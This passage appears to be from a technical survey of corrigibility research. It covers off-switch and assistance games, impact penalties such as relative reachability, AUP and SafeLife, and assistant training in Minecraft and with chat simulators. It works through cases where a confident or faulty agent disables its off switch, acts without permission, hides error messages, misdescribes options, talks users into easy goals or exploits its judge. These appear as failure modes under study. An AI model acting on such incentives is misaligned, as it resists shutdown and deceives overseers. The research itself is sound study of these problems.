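This sum includes no separate reward for teaching or asking questions, but both are worth doing because they lead to better actions later. In an example about office supplies, the person makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The robot initially considers every value of θ from 0 to 1 equally likely. If θ is actually 0.52, a person who maximizes the value of their own two items makes two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot infers that θ is above 0.5, estimates it as 0.75, and makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the person instead makes one of each, their items are worth 0.04 less, but the robot infers that they value the two kinds about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50.

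### The off switch, with numbers

In the off-switch game, a robot can carry out its plan without giving the person a chance to intervene, propose the plan and wait, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. Suppose the robot assigns probability 0.6 to the plan being worth +10 to the person and 0.4 to it being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the person never makes a mistake, they allow the plan when it is good and press the switch when it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

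The robot gains 4 by leaving the switch alone, because the person uses it only when the plan would do harm. A robot that treated shutdown as a random accident would have no such reason to leave it alone. If the switch shut the robot down 40% of the time, whether or not the plan was good, waiting would be worth only 0.6 × 2 = 1.2.

People do make mistakes. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, good plans go ahead with probability 1 − e and bad ones with probability e, and waiting is worth

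0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e.

This is more than 2 only when e is below 0.4. More generally, if a plan is good with probability p, where p is at least 0.5, and the stakes are equal either way, the robot should wait when e is less than 1 − p, meaning the person is wrong less often than the robot expects to be. A robot that is 95% sure of its plan defers only to someone who errs less than 5% of the time.

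The better the robot knows what a person wants, the less reason it has to let that person stop it. Sometimes this is sensible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger an off switch. As *The Veto Variable* (2026) recounts, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and others later made the general point that when people are not perfectly rational, a robot that acts on their underlying preferences can serve them better than one that follows their literal orders. If obeying an order would help the person less, the robot's objective favours disobeying it.

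Designers could keep the robot deferential by making it less certain than the evidence warrants, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculate that this makes it less useful. The robot can still ask permission, but it proposes worse plans because it gives too little weight to what it knows about the person it is helping. The loss grows with the number of plans it has to choose from.

They also point out that in their model, the switch is the robot's only source of information about the goal. Suppose the robot could disable the switch, read the person's diary, and learn for certain whether the plan is good. That would be worth 6, while waiting for a person who errs 10% of the time is worth 5. Trying to serve the person would then give the robot a reason to disable the switch.

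### A minus sign that became a plus

The calculation also assumes that the robot's beliefs about the goal are sound. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, considers robots that can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The risky action is worth 2 or −50. In one robot out of ten, a programming error has changed the minus sign to a plus, so the risky action appears to be worth 2 or 54.

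The faulty robot is still uncertain about θ and still treats the person's orders as evidence. But no evidence about θ can change its choice, since 2 and 54 are both better than 1. If the person orders it to shut down halfway, it carries on, because shutting down is worth 0. Five games in a hundred combine the faulty robot with a θ of 1. The person loses 50 in each, which averages to a loss of 2.5 per game over all games. Since the most anyone can gain from a game is 2, the person would be better off without the robot, whatever they do.

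Carey then hard-codes the robot to obey a shutdown order. The person can now order the safe action, switch off any robot that disobeys, and gain 0.9 on average. This fails when a second route to the risky outcome bypasses the place where the switch can be used, because the faulty robot takes that route. A large reward for shutting down makes the sound robots shut down too. A reward that exactly offsets what the robot would lose by shutting down fails if the robot gains even slightly from avoiding the switch.

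Carey chose the sizes of the error and the loss, so the example doesn't show how often such failures would occur. It matters because an off switch is meant to help when everything else has gone wrong, whereas the deference theorem requires the robot's reward function and initial probabilities to be right, or at least uncertain in the right places. Carey argues that a robot uncertain about everything that could matter would face an intractable amount of computation, and prefers a safeguard that depends only on one small, verified component.

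### Reading people wrongly

A robot learns about a person's goal, θ, from their actions, using a human model, which is an assumption about how a person with a given goal will act. In the best pair of policies, the person may choose actions that teach the robot about θ, and the robot expects this, but real people may simply pursue their goal without trying to teach.

A robot that expects people to teach it learns faster when they do, but can be confidently wrong when they don't. In an invented example, half of a host's guests drink only tea and the other half like both tea and coffee. A guest who likes both and wants to teach the host's robot would ask for coffee, which shows that they don't drink only tea. A robot that expects teaching will therefore be certain that a guest who asks for tea drinks only tea. If guests who like both pick a drink at random, half of them will ask for tea, and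 the robot will be wrong about all of those. After a request for tea, a robot that takes requests literally only raises the probability of "tea only" from 1/2 to 2/3. If the guest was teaching, this robot is less certain than it could have been, but it has not ruled out the truth.

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, shows that even a small chance of misreading a person can make an AI assistant stop deferring to them. In the example, an assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere from −10 to 90, so booking without asking has an expected value of 40. If Alice's answer is always right, asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. If her answer misleads Rob with probability ε, perhaps because of a bad connection or because Alice is fooling herself, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε. Once ε exceeds about 1.2%,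 Rob does better by booking without asking.

If the stakes were equal, a robot that was 90% sure would tolerate an error rate of up to 10%. Rob tolerates far fewer errors because a mistaken "no" loses 45 on average and a mistaken "yes" only 5. If ε is 2%, Rob would still be willing to learn from Alice's answer, but not to let her decide. Even after a "no", the booking would have an expected value of nearly 3, so Rob would book anyway.

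Neth accepts that a robot like Rob is right not to give way to a garbled message if its confidence comes from reasonable initial probabilities. But assistance games were attractive because nobody can write down the right reward function, and the right initial probabilities over reward functions are presumably just as hard to write down. Neth also argues that rare misleading answers are still a problem, because a similar case exists for any error rate above zero if the robot is confident enough. He adds that one failure to ask could have irreversible effects, as with a plan to stop climate change that permanently turns the sky orange.

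These arguments show that deference is not guaranteed, but they are weaker evidence about typical behaviour. At an error rate of 2%, Rob loses only about 0.3 by asking, so a small bonus for asking would restore deference in this case. However, the designer would have to know how large to make the bonus, which again depends on the robot's initial probabilities.

Neth also questions whether advanced AI agents would always value information. The theorem that free information never hurts covers agents that maximise expected utility and are certain to update their beliefs by the rules of probability. It can fail for agents that give extra weight to the worst case, or that use a range of probabilities when they lack the evidence for a single number. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) nevertheless recommends such ranges, and proposes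 securing shutdown another way, by giving shutdown commands strict priority over every other task. Even an excellent hotel would then not outweigh a "no". But a robot might still avoid receiving the command, as Carey's hard-coded robot did, unless the priority also covers keeping the switch within reach.

### When each player sees something different

In the original off-switch game, the person knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* and find that the best robot sometimes acts without permission, even though the person is still perfectly rational.

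In their example, a person wants to delete some files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the robot knows whether the code it has obtained is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely.

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the robot always waits, the person learns nothing about the code from its waiting. Running the code yields −1 on average on version 1.0, so the person refuses, and +2 on version 2.0, so the person agrees. The average payoff over all four cases is 1. The two do better if the robot runs legacy code immediately and waits only with modern code, which the person again allows only on version 2.0. The average payoff is then (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 7/4, so the robot serves a rational person better by bypassing them half the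 time.

If the robot could tell the person which code it has, the person could make every decision and the payoff would rise to 2. Garber and colleagues prove that the robot can always defer if the person knows everything it knows. But in some games, the best robot defers less after the person becomes better informed but still knows less than the robot, or after the two gain a limited means of communication. This can happen because waiting also gives the person information. A robot that waits only when it has modern code reveals its code by waiting, and new information can change which signals are worth sending.

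An assistant may also have reasons to hide things. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) first gives a case where the theory favours openness. An assistant installs some software, which works half the time, on a machine where logging is off. A person can then run an experiment, which gains them 1 if the installation worked and loses them 2 if it failed. With no log, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so the person does not run it. If the assistant switches logging on, the person can run the experiment only when the installation worked, which raises the value of the game from 0 to 0.5. Training on human approval can instead reward an assistant for hiding error messages.

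In other cases the best assistant interferes with what the person sees. It may remove incompatible versions from a list of available software if it has no other way to tell the person which ones will work. It may misdescribe two computers so that the person's choice between them reveals a preference it needs to know. These incentives disappear if the person and the assistant can freely exchange messages that both understand.

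Human error creates a third incentive. Suppose one of two settings for a program is better, by either 1 or 7, and the person is more likely to choose wrongly when the difference is small. A full manual gives the exact difference, while a short summary only identifies the better setting, so the person always expects a difference of 4. Under the standard formula for such errors, with typical noise, a person gets 3.93 on average with the summary and 3.86 with the manual, so the assistant should hide the manual. Emmons and colleagues avoid calling this deception because a person who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate beliefs, but a user who doesn't know the policy could be misled.

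### How hard the game is to solve

All these results concern the best possible policies, which still have to be found. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that the robot can base its decisions on the current state and the probabilities it assigns to θ, without remembering the whole history. This makes an assistance game much easier to solve than cooperative games in general, but solving it exactly can still be far too hard.

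*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, July 2026) established a limit for a version with many rounds. In each round, the person sees a goal, which may differ from the last one, and takes an action. The assistant sees the action and responds, and both receive a reward. With ten goals and ten actions for each player, there are 10²⁰ pairs of policies. The paper gives efficient algorithms whose average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair would have received. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless RP = NP, which few complexity theorists expect and which would mean that randomised algorithms could quickly solve every problem in NP.

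This limit applies to the worst case, and particular games may be much easier. The guarantee also requires the person to follow an algorithm, which makes it harder to use. Earning 63% of the best reward doesn't ensure safety, because a robot could earn that much and still resist shutdown, like the warehouse agent that always blocked its off switch.

### A house with 10⁴⁰⁰ possible designs

Early implementations of assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals, such as which kind of gemstone a player in a gridworld wanted. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) used a version of Minecraft, a video game in which players build with cubic blocks. A person builds a house from a design, and an assistant that can't see the design moves around the same site, placing and breaking blocks. The site measures 11 × 10 × 10 blocks, with ten possibilities for each position, including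 air. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals and over 20,000 possible actions, though most actions are unavailable at any given moment.

The shared reward is the reduction in the number of steps needed to complete the design. A correct block earns +1 and an incorrect one −1, whoever places it. The assistant can help dig the foundations with little knowledge of the design, but it needs to know a lot to add the final decorations.

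Laidlaw and colleagues first trained assistants with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard RL algorithm. In place of a human, they used a simulated person trained to imitate real players. PPO easily learned to build a house when it could see the design, but it learned almost nothing about helping someone else build one.

| Assistant | House completed | Blocks placed or broken by simulated person | House built by assistant |
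|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO without memory | 72.4% | 200 | 2.2% |
| The same, rewarded only for its own actions | 74.0% | 200 | 3.5% |
| The same, with extra training on correct blocks | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

An untrained assistant places blocks roughly at random. If one in ten is right, each block earns 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 on average, while standing still earns 0. So the clearest lesson early in training is to stop building. To discover that building can earn a positive reward, the assistant has to guess the design from the person's actions and then act on the guess. It has to learn both skills from the same reward, which is very noisy because it also changes with everything the person does.

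Rewarding the assistant only for its own actions removes some of the noise and helped a little, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that it no longer solves the assistance game and could be dangerous. Under the shared reward, the last block of a wall is worth 1 to the assistant no matter who places it. Under the assistant's own reward, it is worth 1 only if the assistant places the block itself, so the assistant may have an incentive to keep the person from building. In theory, the assistant cooperates because it shares the person's reward, and this change removes the shared reward. The simulated person placed or broke 200 blocks with or without the assistant, so the table shows no sign that the assistant got in the way. Laidlaw and colleagues tried 21 combinations of changes to PPO. None did better than 7.2%, and one assistant did so much damage that its contribution was −14%.

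### Separating the guess from the plan

AssistanceZero, the algorithm that worked, keeps the shared reward and separates predicting the person's goal from choosing actions. It extends AlphaZero, which mastered chess and Go by combining a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search. AlphaZero can look ahead in chess because it is given the rules. Looking ahead as an assistant also requires predicting what the person will do next and which blocks are correct, so AssistanceZero trains its network to predict both.

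For each position on the site, the network estimates how likely each type of block is to belong there. If a wooden plank has an 80% chance of belonging, placing one is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. At 40% the value is −0.2, so the assistant does better to wait and watch. The search combines these estimates with predictions of the person's next moves. During training, the program can compare the network's guesses with the actual design, which gives the network direct feedback about the goal at every position. PPO had to learn about the goal from changes in the total reward.

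The assistant built about 27% of the house and saved the simulated person 42 actions. It did equally well when Laidlaw and colleagues switched off the search after training, so the improvement did not come from extra computation during play. Memory was essential, however, since an assistant that could not remember earlier steps contributed nothing in a separate test.

### Choosing a stand-in for the person

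The assistant needed a simulated person to train with, and Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight. Two learned by RL to build the house as well as possible. Three imitated recordings of five people, who built alone in half of the 18 sessions and with an experienced player's help in the other half. The last three combined this imitation with planning to choose actions that were both useful and typical of people. The table shows the two RL models and, of the other six, those that used all the recordings.

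| Human model | Error in predicting real people's actions (lower is better) | House completed after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| RL with PPO | 12.23 | 99% |
| RL with AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation with planning | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The models trained for reward were too good at building and predicted real people badly. Laidlaw and colleagues note that Carroll and others had found the same in earlier work on human-machine cooperation. Models that only imitated people predicted individual actions best but built too slowly, probably because small mistakes accumulated. Models that combined imitation with planning predicted nearly as well and built about as fast as a real person. They also produced the assistants that cooperated best with the other simulated people, while the models trained only for reward produced the worst.

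This also bears on the off-switch game, which assumes a "noisily rational" human who usually picks the better option and errs mostly when little is at stake. The PPO model approximates that kind of human, and it was the worst predictor of the eight. People may be more predictable when choosing whether to stop or continue than when building a house. Still, the robot's reason to defer depends on how often it expects the person to be wrong, and a poor human model will misestimate that.

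### Sixteen people and an assistant

In the final test, 16 people each built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it once alone, once with AssistanceZero, once with an assistant trained by imitation, and once with an expert human, in varying order. They did not know which assistant they had.

Participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation assistant and 4.0 for the expert. The margins of error were between 0.3 and 0.5, so the advantage over imitation is clear despite the small sample. Participants also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when building alone. They particularly liked how it responded to corrections. When it built a wall too high and the person broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

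The imitation assistant was a weak baseline because it had only nine recordings of a human assistant to imitate, although it had first learned to predict a simulated builder's actions in 10,000 games. Laidlaw and colleagues presented assistance games as an alternative to RL from human feedback but did not compare the two. They thought raters would struggle to judge single actions, such as a step to the left, out of context.

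The study shows that an assistant can learn to help with a hidden goal on a scale that had seemed out of reach. It measured helpfulness and did not test whether the assistant would let someone shut it down. The assistant came closest to deference when it learned from a broken block, as the theory predicts, because the correction is evidence about the design. But it had no off switch and nothing to gain by preventing a correction. Testing whether it would accept being shut down would require a switch that it could disable and people who sometimes pressed the switch by mistake.

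The experiment also did not include the conditions under which deference is supposed to fail. The reward function was correct, the test houses came from the same collection as the training houses, and both players could see the whole site. Only the assistant learned, while the simulated person followed a fixed policy. Training therefore did not produce the pair of policies the original theory describes, in which one player teaches and the other learns.

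### Assistants that talk

Laidlaw and colleagues sketch how to train a language model in the same way. Chat messages would be the actions, and a written description of a task would be the hidden goal. One language model would play the user, and another would judge whether the conversation had completed the task. The assistant would have a reason to ask questions because it would have to find out what the user wanted over several turns. They also expect it to have less incentive to deceive the user, since the judge would have the task description and would not be fooled by the same deception.

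*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with nearly all of these elements. The assistant was a small language model that talked with a simulated user for up to five turns. The user had an aim taken from a real conversation, such as making a text more concise. The assistant could not see the aim, but the models that scored the conversation could. The experiment compared two simulated users and kept everything else the same. One was a language model told to play a user, which is the usual method. The other was the same model after training on messages that real people had sent to chatbots.

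They then asked 283 people to compare the results. The assistant trained with the role-playing user earned higher rewards during training, but people preferred it to the untrained assistant only 51% of the time, no better than chance. The assistant trained with the more realistic user won 58% of its comparisons with the untrained one. Role-playing models tend to be cooperative and write well-organised messages, so an assistant trained only with them doesn't learn to help real users, who skip steps, rephrase things confusingly and get annoyed.

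Using a larger model to play the user did not fix this. In an automated test on real tasks, larger role-playing models produced assistants that were little or no better. When the simulated user was a model trained on real messages, making it larger raised the trained assistant's win rate over the untrained one from 68% to 75%. The choice of simulated user mattered most in creative writing and made no significant difference in mathematics or programming, where success depends less on learning what the person wants.

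The move to language also brings back the risk that a model can learn to exploit its judge. In the Minecraft game, a program counted the correct blocks, but here the reward is a language model's opinion. In Kenton and colleagues' debate experiments, the proposers learned to impersonate their judge. Suh and colleagues were aware of the risk and used different judges for the automated test.

*Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) questions whether a conversation has a fixed hidden goal. A customer may start with "buy cake ingredients", decide on a vanilla cake for 12, and later add that it must be dairy-free. Nobody could list the possible goals beforehand, and the customer may not have started with the later ones in mind. The paper's version of the game therefore replaces θ with a set of goals, written in ordinary language, that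 can grow and shrink.

Their method, GOOD, uses existing language models instead of training a new one. After each exchange, a model proposes sets of goals that the user might have. It then compares the sets in pairs and judges which is more likely. A set with eight points for wins and two for losses gets a score of 0.8. The assistant acts on sets that score high enough and can ask about the others. In simulated shopping, household robotics and programming, GOOD matched users' intentions better than assistants that did not track goals. The goals are written in plain language, so a person can read which ones the assistant has inferred. Ma and colleagues do not claim that the method finds the best policy.

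In the version of the game where the user's goals can change, the reward is the number of current goals that the assistant has satisfied. An assistant trained on this reward could therefore gain by talking the user into goals that are easy to satisfy. GOOD is not trained on that reward, so it does not have this incentive. Neth raises the same worry about the off-switch game, where Rob's proposal might itself change what Alice wants, and notes that being able to switch Rob off would not solve the problem.

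## Impact penalties: completing a task without side effects

Unlike assistance games, in which a robot tries to learn what a person cares about, impact penalties are designed to work without that knowledge. A side effect is a change to the world that the task did not require and the reward does not cover. A designer who penalizes a cleaning robot for breaking vases has still not accounted for scratched floors, spilt paint or a frightened cat, so an impact penalty applies to any change at all.

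An outright ban on irreversible changes would be too strict. Krakovna and colleagues compare an agent that has to cross a room with a vase in its path and an agent that has to make an omelette. Walking round the vase costs a little time, but nobody can make an omelette without breaking eggs, so a ban would rule out the omelette however much somebody wanted it. They therefore use a penalty with an adjustable weight, β. At each step the agent receives

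task reward − β × (deviation of the world from a baseline).

With a suitable β, the penalty is large enough to stop the agent from breaking the vase to save time, but small enough to let it break the eggs to make the omelette. The designer still has to choose a baseline and decide how to measure the world's deviation from it.

### Measuring how much an action changes

One simple measure of impact is whether the agent can still return to the baseline state. The penalty reaches its maximum after a single irreversible action, so an agent that has broken one vase can break a hundred more without further penalty. Krakovna and colleagues demonstrated the problem in a gridworld where a box blocks the agent's way. Pushing the box sideways takes slightly longer but leaves it movable, while pushing it down wedges it permanently in a corner. Even after a sideways push, the agent can't restore the exact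 starting position, because moving the box back leaves the agent on the wrong side of it. Both pushes therefore receive the same penalty, so the agent takes the shorter route and wedges the box.

Their alternative, relative reachability, depends on how many situations the agent can no longer bring about. Let R(x; y) be a number from 0 to 1 that says how easily the agent can get from state x to state y. It is 1 if the agent is already there and, in the discounted version, falls with every step the journey takes. The penalty is the average, over all states y, of

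max(R(baseline; y) − R(current state; y), 0).

Suppose the agent could easily reach all 100 states of a gridworld. If wedging the box puts 40 of them out of reach, the penalty is about 0.40. If pushing it sideways puts 5 out of reach, the penalty is about 0.05, so the agent has a reason to take the longer route.

Attainable utility preservation (AUP), from the 2019 paper by Turner and colleagues, replaces states with goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary goals, which the agent doesn't have to achieve but should remain able to achieve. Its reward for taking action a in state s is

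R(s, a) − λ × Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

R(s, a) is the task reward, and ∅ means doing nothing for one step. Qᵢ(s, a) is the total discounted reward the agent could expect for auxiliary goal i if it took action a now and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The sums run over all the auxiliary goals. The vertical bars make gains count as much as losses, and dividing by the second sum stops the penalty from depending on the units of the auxiliary rewards. λ sets the penalty's weight.

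Turner and colleagues generated the auxiliary goals by giving every state a random reward between 0 and 1. They reasoned that damaging a factory's equipment interferes with almost every goal that involves the equipment. An agent that stays able to achieve many arbitrary goals will therefore often stay able to achieve the goal its designers should have given it, even if nobody has written that goal down.

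In this example of a single step, the agent is standing above a crate and has three auxiliary goals. The numbers are invented except for λ = 0.67, the setting in most of the tests.

| Action | Goal 1 | Goal 2 | Goal 3 | Total change | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 8 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Push the crate into the corner | 4 | 8 | 7 | 6 + 0 + 1 = 7 | 0.67 × 7/24 ≈ 0.195 |
| Step to the side | 9.9 | 8.1 | 5.9 | 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.3 | 0.67 × 0.3/24 ≈ 0.008 |

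If the detour takes two extra steps, it adds about 0.017 in penalties and, with the discount factor of 0.996, reduces the discounted reward by less than 0.01. Pushing the crate adds a penalty of 0.195, so the agent goes around it, although no goal involves crates.

Turner and colleagues prove that a standard learning algorithm, given enough experience, settles on fixed values for this reward. The theorem doesn't show that an agent acting on those values will avoid what people would call side effects, so the evidence for that claim comes from experiments.

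### Three baselines and their faults

Using the starting state of the world as the baseline, the obvious choice, gives the agent a reason to prevent changes that would happen without it. This fault is known as interference. Krakovna and colleagues demonstrated it in a gridworld where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. Eating the sushi is an irreversible departure from the starting state. The agent could reach its goal just as quickly without touching the dish, but with this baseline and either relative reachability or AUP's measure, it took the sushi off the belt.

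Another baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had never acted. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent leaves the dish alone. This baseline has a different fault, called offsetting, which appears when the task is to prevent something. In another gridworld, the agent gets a reward of 50 for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase breaks in the world where the agent never acted, so the agent is penalized, say by 2, for every step on which the vase is intact. If 18 steps remain after the rescue, the agent loses 36 by keeping the vase safe. If it instead puts the vase back on the belt and lets it break, it avoids most of that penalty and keeps the 50. With this baseline, agents did this under several versions of the penalty.

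The stepwise baseline, used in the AUP formula, compares each action with doing nothing at that step. The agent is penalized for rescuing the vase only once, when it earns the reward, and gains nothing by breaking it later. But this baseline handles delayed harm poorly. If the agent places a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later. When the vase does break, the agent isn't penalized, because the vase would have broken even if the agent had done nothing at that step.

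Turner and colleagues show how large the error can be with an agent that will be off for good unless it disables its off switch within two steps. If an auxiliary goal is worth 1 for every step the agent stays on, and the discount factor is 0.996, disabling the switch immediately is worth 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250. Doing nothing for one step is worth 249, because the agent can still disable the switch at the next. The penalty for disabling it is therefore based on a difference of only 1, although an agent that left the switch alone would lose everything. The fix is to imagine the agent doing nothing for several more steps after each option, then compare the results. By then the agent is on in one imagined future and off in the other, so the difference is large.

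This repair needs a way to predict the future, and it doesn't help when doing nothing is dangerous. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road. If it does nothing, the car crashes, so spilling coffee on the seats looks harmless by comparison. A better baseline would be to keep following the road, but they see no general way to define such a baseline.

### Five tests, and one agent that passed them all

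Turner and colleagues compared these choices in five gridworlds, varying one feature of AUP at a time. The agent should not wedge a crate in a corner, bump into a person, disable its off switch, put a rescued vase back on the conveyor belt, or stop a pallet on its way to somebody.

| Agent | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes |
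| Relative reachability | Passes | Passes | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| AUP | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| AUP, never-acted baseline | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| AUP, penalty for losses only | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| AUP, learned without a model of the world | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes |

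The vase and pallet columns show the faults of the baselines. The off-switch column shows why AUP penalizes gains as well as losses in the agent's ability to achieve goals. An agent can achieve almost any goal better if it stays on than if it is shut down, so an agent penalized only for losses can disable the switch without penalty. But penalizing gains also penalizes the agent for improving things, and Krakovna and colleagues warn that this can get in the way of useful work.

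The last row matters most for anyone who wants to train such an agent. The agent that passed every test had learned the values of its auxiliary goals by trial and error, but it chose its actions by planning nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the gridworld. The version without a model could not predict the delayed effect of disabling its switch. It left the switch alone only when λ was above 1, and at those weights it never finished a task because finishing earned a negative reward. Reaching the goal ends the episode, which reduces every auxiliary value to zero and makes the fraction in the formula equal to 1, so the agent receives 1 − λ.

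In the same off-switch gridworld, Krakovna and colleagues found that every penalty with the starting-state baseline kept the agent from disabling the switch, while Turner and colleagues' version failed. The penalty's weight, λ, may explain the difference. Turner and colleagues kept it at 0.67 for that comparison, whereas Krakovna and colleagues tried weights from 0.1 to 300 in each gridworld and kept whichever scored best on a hidden performance measure that included safety. A designer who doesn't know what the side effects are can't tune the weight this way. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a weight so high that the agent does nothing, then lowering it until the agent becomes useful. This needs no list of side effects, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent becomes useful before it becomes harmful.

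### SafeLife

Relative reachability requires comparing every pair of states, which is feasible in a gridworld with 50 states (2,500 pairs) but not in an environment with billions. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced an environment of that size to test whether such methods work outside small, hand-made puzzles.

SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which every cell of a grid is alive or dead. A dead cell with exactly three living neighbours comes to life, and a living cell survives only if it has two or three. Small disturbances can therefore spread a long way. The agent walks around the grid and can create or destroy living cells next to it. It earns reward for building patterns on blue squares or for removing red cells. The green patterns scattered among them don't affect the reward. Some levels also contain spawners, which keep producing yellow cells at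 random. A program generates the levels, so designers can't tailor an agent to a few of them.

The experimenters measure side effects by comparing the green cells at the end with those that would have been there without the agent. The score is roughly the least moving, adding and removing of cells needed to turn one arrangement into the other, and a perfectly safe agent scores zero. The agent must not train on this score, because that would in effect tell it which side effects to avoid.

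Wainwright and Eckersley trained agents with PPO and a simple penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state. The penalty helped a little on levels where nothing moved by itself. When the task was to remove red cells, a penalty weight of 1 reduced the side-effect score from 0.27 to 0.19 (1 is the most damage possible), but it also reduced the share of the task completed from 76% to 70%. Doubling the weight reduced them to 0.10 and 53%.

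With spawners present, the agent behaved as it had with the sushi. A weight of 0.5 raised the disturbance to the yellow cells from 0.09, about the level of random noise, to 0.91, because the agent kept destroying new cells to restore the starting state. On levels where the agent only had to walk to an exit, a weight of 0.1 cut its success rate from 64% to 6.7% without reducing side effects.

### AUP with a single random goal

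AUP's original method also fails at this scale. An agent can't learn to pursue a goal that assigns an unrelated random reward to each of billions of states, because the reward in one state doesn't help it predict the reward in another. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) replaced the set of goals with a single goal, which they generated in three stages.

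The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps while the program collected images of the game. The researchers then trained an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image and tries to reconstruct it, to reduce each image to a single number. That number became the reward for the auxiliary goal. It had no intended meaning, but similar images tended to get similar numbers, so the goal was learnable. The agent next spent a million steps learning how well it could pursue this goal from different situations. It then trained on the real task for 3.9 million steps, receiving a penalty whenever an action changed its ability to raise the number.

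They compared it with plain PPO and with PPO plus a penalty for any change from the starting state, like the one Wainwright and Eckersley had tried.

| Task | AUP's reward compared with no penalty | AUP's side effects compared with no penalty | Starting-state penalty compared with AUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, easy static levels | Higher | 28% | Similar side effects, less reward |
| Remove patterns, static levels | About the same | About 75% | Far fewer side effects, less reward |
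| Build patterns, static levels with more green cells | Lower | 63% | Fewer side effects, less reward |
| Build patterns, levels with spawners | 111% | 39% | Usually no reward at all |

AUP was least effective when the task was to remove patterns, where it eliminated only a quarter of the side effects. It earned less than an agent with no penalty only on the levels with more green cells. The crude penalty did well on static levels because the agent causes every change from the starting state there, so the penalty closely tracks the hidden measure of side effects. AUP had its clearest advantage on levels with spawners, where some changes happen without the agent and the crude penalty no longer tracks that measure.

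Surprisingly, AUP sometimes earned more reward than an agent without a penalty. Wainwright and Eckersley had expected safety to reduce performance. A penalty cannot raise the maximum task reward a policy can earn, but PPO without a penalty had not found the policy that earns that maximum. AUP learned faster once its task training began, and Turner and colleagues suspect that the penalty happened to guide the agent towards useful behaviour.

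The size of the benefit is less certain than the table suggests. Most agents were tested on the same eight levels they had trained on. When the easy building task was run again with the same settings, AUP had just over half the side effects of PPO, compared with 28% in the first set of runs. The data suggest that results depend on which levels the program happens to generate. Side effects also tended to increase when agents trained on more levels. Even so, AUP at its worst setting had fewer side effects than PPO for every number of levels tested, including when every episode used a new level.

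### How heavy the penalty should be

AUP is also sensitive to the penalty's weight, λ. In SafeLife, the researchers gradually raised λ from 0.001 to 0.1 during task training. With a final value of 0.5, the agent became more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving.

Raising the weight slowly matters because, early in training, an agent's actions disturb a lot and achieve little. If the penalty is heavy from the start, doing nothing is the best behaviour the agent can find, and it never learns that a careful policy would get more reward. Untrained assistants in Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft game stopped building for much the same reason.

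The penalty also applies only to the agent's final behaviour. An agent can still cause expensive damage during training, and AUP begins with 100,000 steps of random behaviour. That is harmless in a simulation, but a robot in a real factory would need some other protection.

### Why one goal might be enough

Part of the answer is mathematical. Suppose an auxiliary goal gives between 0 and 1 at each step, and the agent can certainly get from one state to another, and back again, in at most k steps each way. Turner and colleagues prove that the goal's attainable value in the two states can differ by at most

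(1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ).

With SafeLife's discount factor of 0.97 and k = 2, this limit is about 2, compared with a maximum difference of about 33. If the agent moves a crate and can soon put it back, the penalty is small, whichever goal the random process has produced. This is an advantage over the starting-state penalty, which is the same whether the crate is still movable or wedged.

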